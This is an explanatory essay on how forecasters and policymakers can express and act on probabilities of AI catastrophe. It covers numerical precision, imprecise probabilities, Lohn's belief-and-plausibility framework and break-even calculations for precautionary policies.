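People who refuse to give a probability still act as if they had one. Someone who turns down insurance that costs $100 and covers a $10,000 loss acts as though the chance of the loss is below 1%, if they care only about the money. Ezra Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, makes a similar point about governments in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Legislators who hold hearings on extinction from AI assume that the risk is large enough to deserve their time, but they seldom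 say how large. If they did, others could say whether they were more or less worried, and why.

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, remarked that a "high" risk from AI could mean 2%, 40% or 80%. The event itself was often just as unclear. When Karger's team read earlier work, they found definitions of AI risk that ranged from annoyance to extinction, and they spent about six months writing precise questions for the 2022 tournament. Asking for a number is therefore useful partly because someone has to define the event first.

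Vague words have caused trouble in other fields. In 1961 the American joint chiefs of staff thought a planned invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success, and told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". According to Mellers and colleagues, the general who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy apparently took it to mean something better. The invasion, at the Bay of Pigs, failed. Friedman and colleagues report that in 1977 the general still regretted not insisting on figures. The same words can also mean different probabilities for different events. Most people think "a good chance" of being assaulted means a higher probability than "a good chance" of rain.

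Numbers don't guarantee understanding either. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower, cite this as evidence that the numbers confuse people. But the example supports Karger's side at least as well, because nobody would have noticed the disagreement if Khan had said only that she was optimistic.

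Karger acknowledges that a policymaker can hardly rely on an unexplained number from strangers on the internet. American intelligence agencies tried crowd forecasting but made little use of it in their reports, partly because decision makers wanted to know the reasons behind the forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor also want forecasters to publish their evidence and methods, and they praise the 2022 tournament for doing so. They disagree with Karger about whether a probability published with its reasons should influence a decision to restrict AI at all.

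### How much precision is real?

A common objection to numerical probabilities is that they suggest more knowledge than the forecaster has. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this on 888,328 geopolitical forecasts in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. They rounded people's probabilities to a few broad categories, like those that intelligence analysts use. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, so the extra detail was meaningful.

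Mellers and colleagues report how much rounding to seven categories increased the average Brier score.

| Group | Seven equal categories | Seven unequal categories, as in official guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Trained teams | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Superforecasters | 10.4% | 6.1% |

Precision hardly mattered for untrained people, but sorting superforecasters' probabilities into categories lost information. The median superforecaster's score worsened by only 1.7% under the official categories, so the averages somewhat overstate the typical loss.

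This is good evidence for using numbers, but even the finest scale in the analysis had steps of about one percentage point, too wide for the probabilities in the dispute over AI. Jeffrey Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which studies the risk of mass killings, that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. But organizers could still score forecasts of those events within months. Karger says researchers don't know how to elicit very low probabilities.

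Stating a probability as a number can also affect the people who give or receive it. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Decision makers who received numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering information. But professionals who had to produce the numbers themselves became more overconfident, especially the least accurate ones.

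### Giving a range

Forecasters who think a single number is too precise can give a range instead. The statistician Peter Walley developed a theory of such *imprecise probabilities* in a 1991 book. For a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens, the lower probability is the most a person would pay to buy it, and the upper probability is the least they would accept to sell it. Someone with a range of 10% to 80% would buy at 10 cents or less, sell at 80 cents or more, and do neither in between. Someone with a single probability of 40% would buy below 40 cents and sell above it.

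The philosopher James Joyce defends ranges of probabilities because he thinks beliefs should reflect how much evidence there is. A person might give heads 50% for a coin they have tossed a thousand times and also for a coin of unknown bias, though they know far more about the first. Joyce represents the second belief as a set of probabilities, like the opinions of a committee. The person should take a bet if every member agrees that it is good, but if the members disagree, the evidence doesn't determine whether to take it.

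The philosopher Adam Elga objected in 2010 that ranges of probabilities give poor guidance on bets. Suppose someone is offered two bets on the same claim in quick succession. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. The first bet is attractive at any probability below 60% and the second at any probability above 40%, so a person with a single probability will always want at least one. But with a range of 10% to 80%, the expected result of the first bet runs from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and that of the second from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. Because each bet is attractive at some probabilities in the range and unattractive at others, the person may refuse both and give up a guaranteed $5.

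One reply is that the person should consider the two bets together. Elga answers that once they have refused the first bet, the second has the same prospects as it would if it were the only bet offered, so it is unclear why the refusal should matter. In 2014 the philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele replied that Elga asks too much. A range allows a person to refuse each bet but doesn't force them to, and someone who knows the second is coming can plan to take at least one. A person could also pick one probability from the range and stick to it, but that gives up most of the advantage of having a range.

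Elga's bets are a serious problem for a theory of perfect rationality, but governments rarely turn down guaranteed gains in this way. A more practical difficulty is that a wide range leaves many decisions open, and evidence may not narrow it. If everyone accepts evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, a range of 0.12% to 20% becomes 1.2% to 71%. Forecasters must also choose the ends of their ranges, and a skeptic who says 0.01% to 1% will still disagree with a worried colleague who says 5% to 50%.

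### Belief and plausibility

Evidence theory, which the statistician Glenn Shafer set out in a 1976 book, separates what the evidence supports from what it leaves open. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and *plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes using the theory for AI in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026).

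Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one side in six definitely has a star, so the belief that a star will come up is 1/6. Two sides definitely don't, so at most four could, and the plausibility is 4/6. Someone asked for a single probability might say 1/3, because a third of the visible sides have stars. All three answers are sensible, and the gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three unseen sides.

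Lohn writes an expert's opinion as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, these are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. To get a probability, he divides the first number by the sum of the first two. A policymaker who hears only "25%" for the chance of catastrophe therefore can't tell whether it came from an expert who thinks they know everything relevant, [0.25, 0.75, 0], or from one who knows almost nothing, [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The first considers catastrophe fairly implausible, while the second thinks it almost entirely plausible but sees hardly any evidence for it.

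The conversion to a probability is the weak point. Lohn's formula assumes that the unknown part would turn out like the known part, as if a third of the unseen sides had stars because a third of the visible sides do. Someone could just as well assume that the unknown part is split evenly between the two outcomes.

| Opinion | Belief | Plausibility | Probability by Lohn's formula | Probability with ignorance split evenly |
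|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] (the die) | 17% | 67% | 33% | 42% |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |

The last row is another of Lohn's examples, for experts who say "25%" when they mean belief. His formula turns that 25% into certainty because it leaves out everything the expert doesn't know. Choosing how to account for that ignorance amounts to choosing a prior, so people who disagreed about priors will disagree about this too.

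Lohn shows that the two groups in the 2023 project could have had identical belief in catastrophe despite starting with medians of 0.1% and 25%. Written as [belief, disbelief, ignorance], the skeptics' opinion might have been [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. The groups would then disagree about the evidence against catastrophe. If ignorance is split evenly between the two outcomes, these opinions give probabilities of 25% and 50%, so the 250-fold gap becomes twofold. Nobody asked the participants for these numbers. Lohn thinks their actual arguments suggest that the concerned group saw more evidence for catastrophe and the skeptics more evidence against it, which would be an ordinary disagreement.

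When an analyst combines expert opinions, the result also depends on how the analyst treats ignorance and conflict. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the analyst treats the rest of each opinion as ignorance, the combined belief is 32% and the plausibility is 100%. If the analyst instead treats the rest as certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the standard formula, Dempster's rule, gives 4.2% for both belief and plausibility. Bayes' rule gives the same result if the experts started from a shared prior of 50%. Yager's rule counts the conflict between the experts as ignorance, and in this second case it gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%.

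Lohn concedes that having several formulas with strange and varied results is an important shortcoming, and that belief and plausibility also put numbers on something unknowable. He advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for the event and against it. The answers could distinguish an expert who is confident of safety from one who has no idea, and more research is a natural response to the second. They would describe the disagreement between experts better, but wouldn't resolve it.

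### When does the gap change a decision?

In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher complains that when colleagues dismiss AI risk, it is usually unclear whether they consider the risk negligible or think people should ignore it anyway. A simple calculation can separate the two. A precaution is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above

break-even probability = cost ÷ (loss × share of the risk removed).

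Suppose a government values avoiding an AI catastrophe at $1,000 trillion, or roughly nine years of world output, and is considering three policies that would each cut the risk by a tenth. All the figures are invented.

| Policy | Cost | Break-even probability | Worth it at 0.12%? | Worth it at 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests and incident reports | $10 billion | 0.01% | Yes | Yes |
| Strict limits on the largest AI systems | $2 trillion | 2% | No | Yes |
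| A long worldwide halt | $50 trillion | 50% | No | No |

The skeptic and the worried forecaster agree about the first and last policies despite their different probabilities, but they would disagree about any such policy that costs between $120 billion and $20 trillion. The government can decide on the cheap tests even though nobody can tell a 0.12% risk from a 1% risk, because it only needs to know that the risk is above 0.01%. If it rejects the limits because of their cost, it acts as though the risk is below 2%, whether or not any official has named a number.

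One skeptic in the 2023 project said that skeptics consider a 1% risk high. Another comment was that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity call for the same response. With the table's figures, that is true of the tests and the halt but not of the limits, which are worth adopting at 25% but not at 1%. The remarks suggest that skeptics would support many precautions if they thought the risk was 1%. But their median estimate was about an eighth of that, so the remarks don't show which precautions they would support at their own estimate.

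The result also depends on the other numbers. If the skeptic thinks the loss would be a hundred times larger, because it includes future generations, the limits break even at 0.02% and both people support them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the extreme version of this argument to Pascal's wager. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero justifies any expense, and forecasts no longer matter. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* proposes that before acting on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, people should be confident of a lower bound for the probability and an upper bound for the stakes, and should look for other dangers with as high an expected loss. For AI catastrophe, skeptics and concerned forecasters can't agree on such a lower bound.

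Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that a forecast of catastrophe usually includes people's efforts to prevent it. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, people would probably try to divert it, and a risk of impact that was low because of those efforts would be no argument against making them. Deciding whether to adopt a policy requires two probabilities, one with the policy and one without it, and a single figure for the risk of AI catastrophe provides neither. Saeri and colleagues' Delphi panel gave both for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.5% without new precautions and 12% with them.

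Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. This standard is stricter than the one in the table, and the safety tests would not meet it unless they had other benefits, such as catching ordinary faults. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways asked why policies shouldn't also have to work well if the risk is high. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public should assess risks, argues that the bar for taking a possible catastrophe seriously should be low. A low bar is easiest to accept for research and monitoring, which cost little compared with the possible loss.

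For a policy like the limits on large systems, no method in this section removes the need to choose between the estimates. The range from 0.12% to 20% includes the 2% threshold, and separating evidence from ignorance doesn't settle how to treat the ignorance. A government that went ahead would rely on one group's starting point and would have to justify that to the people the limits burden.
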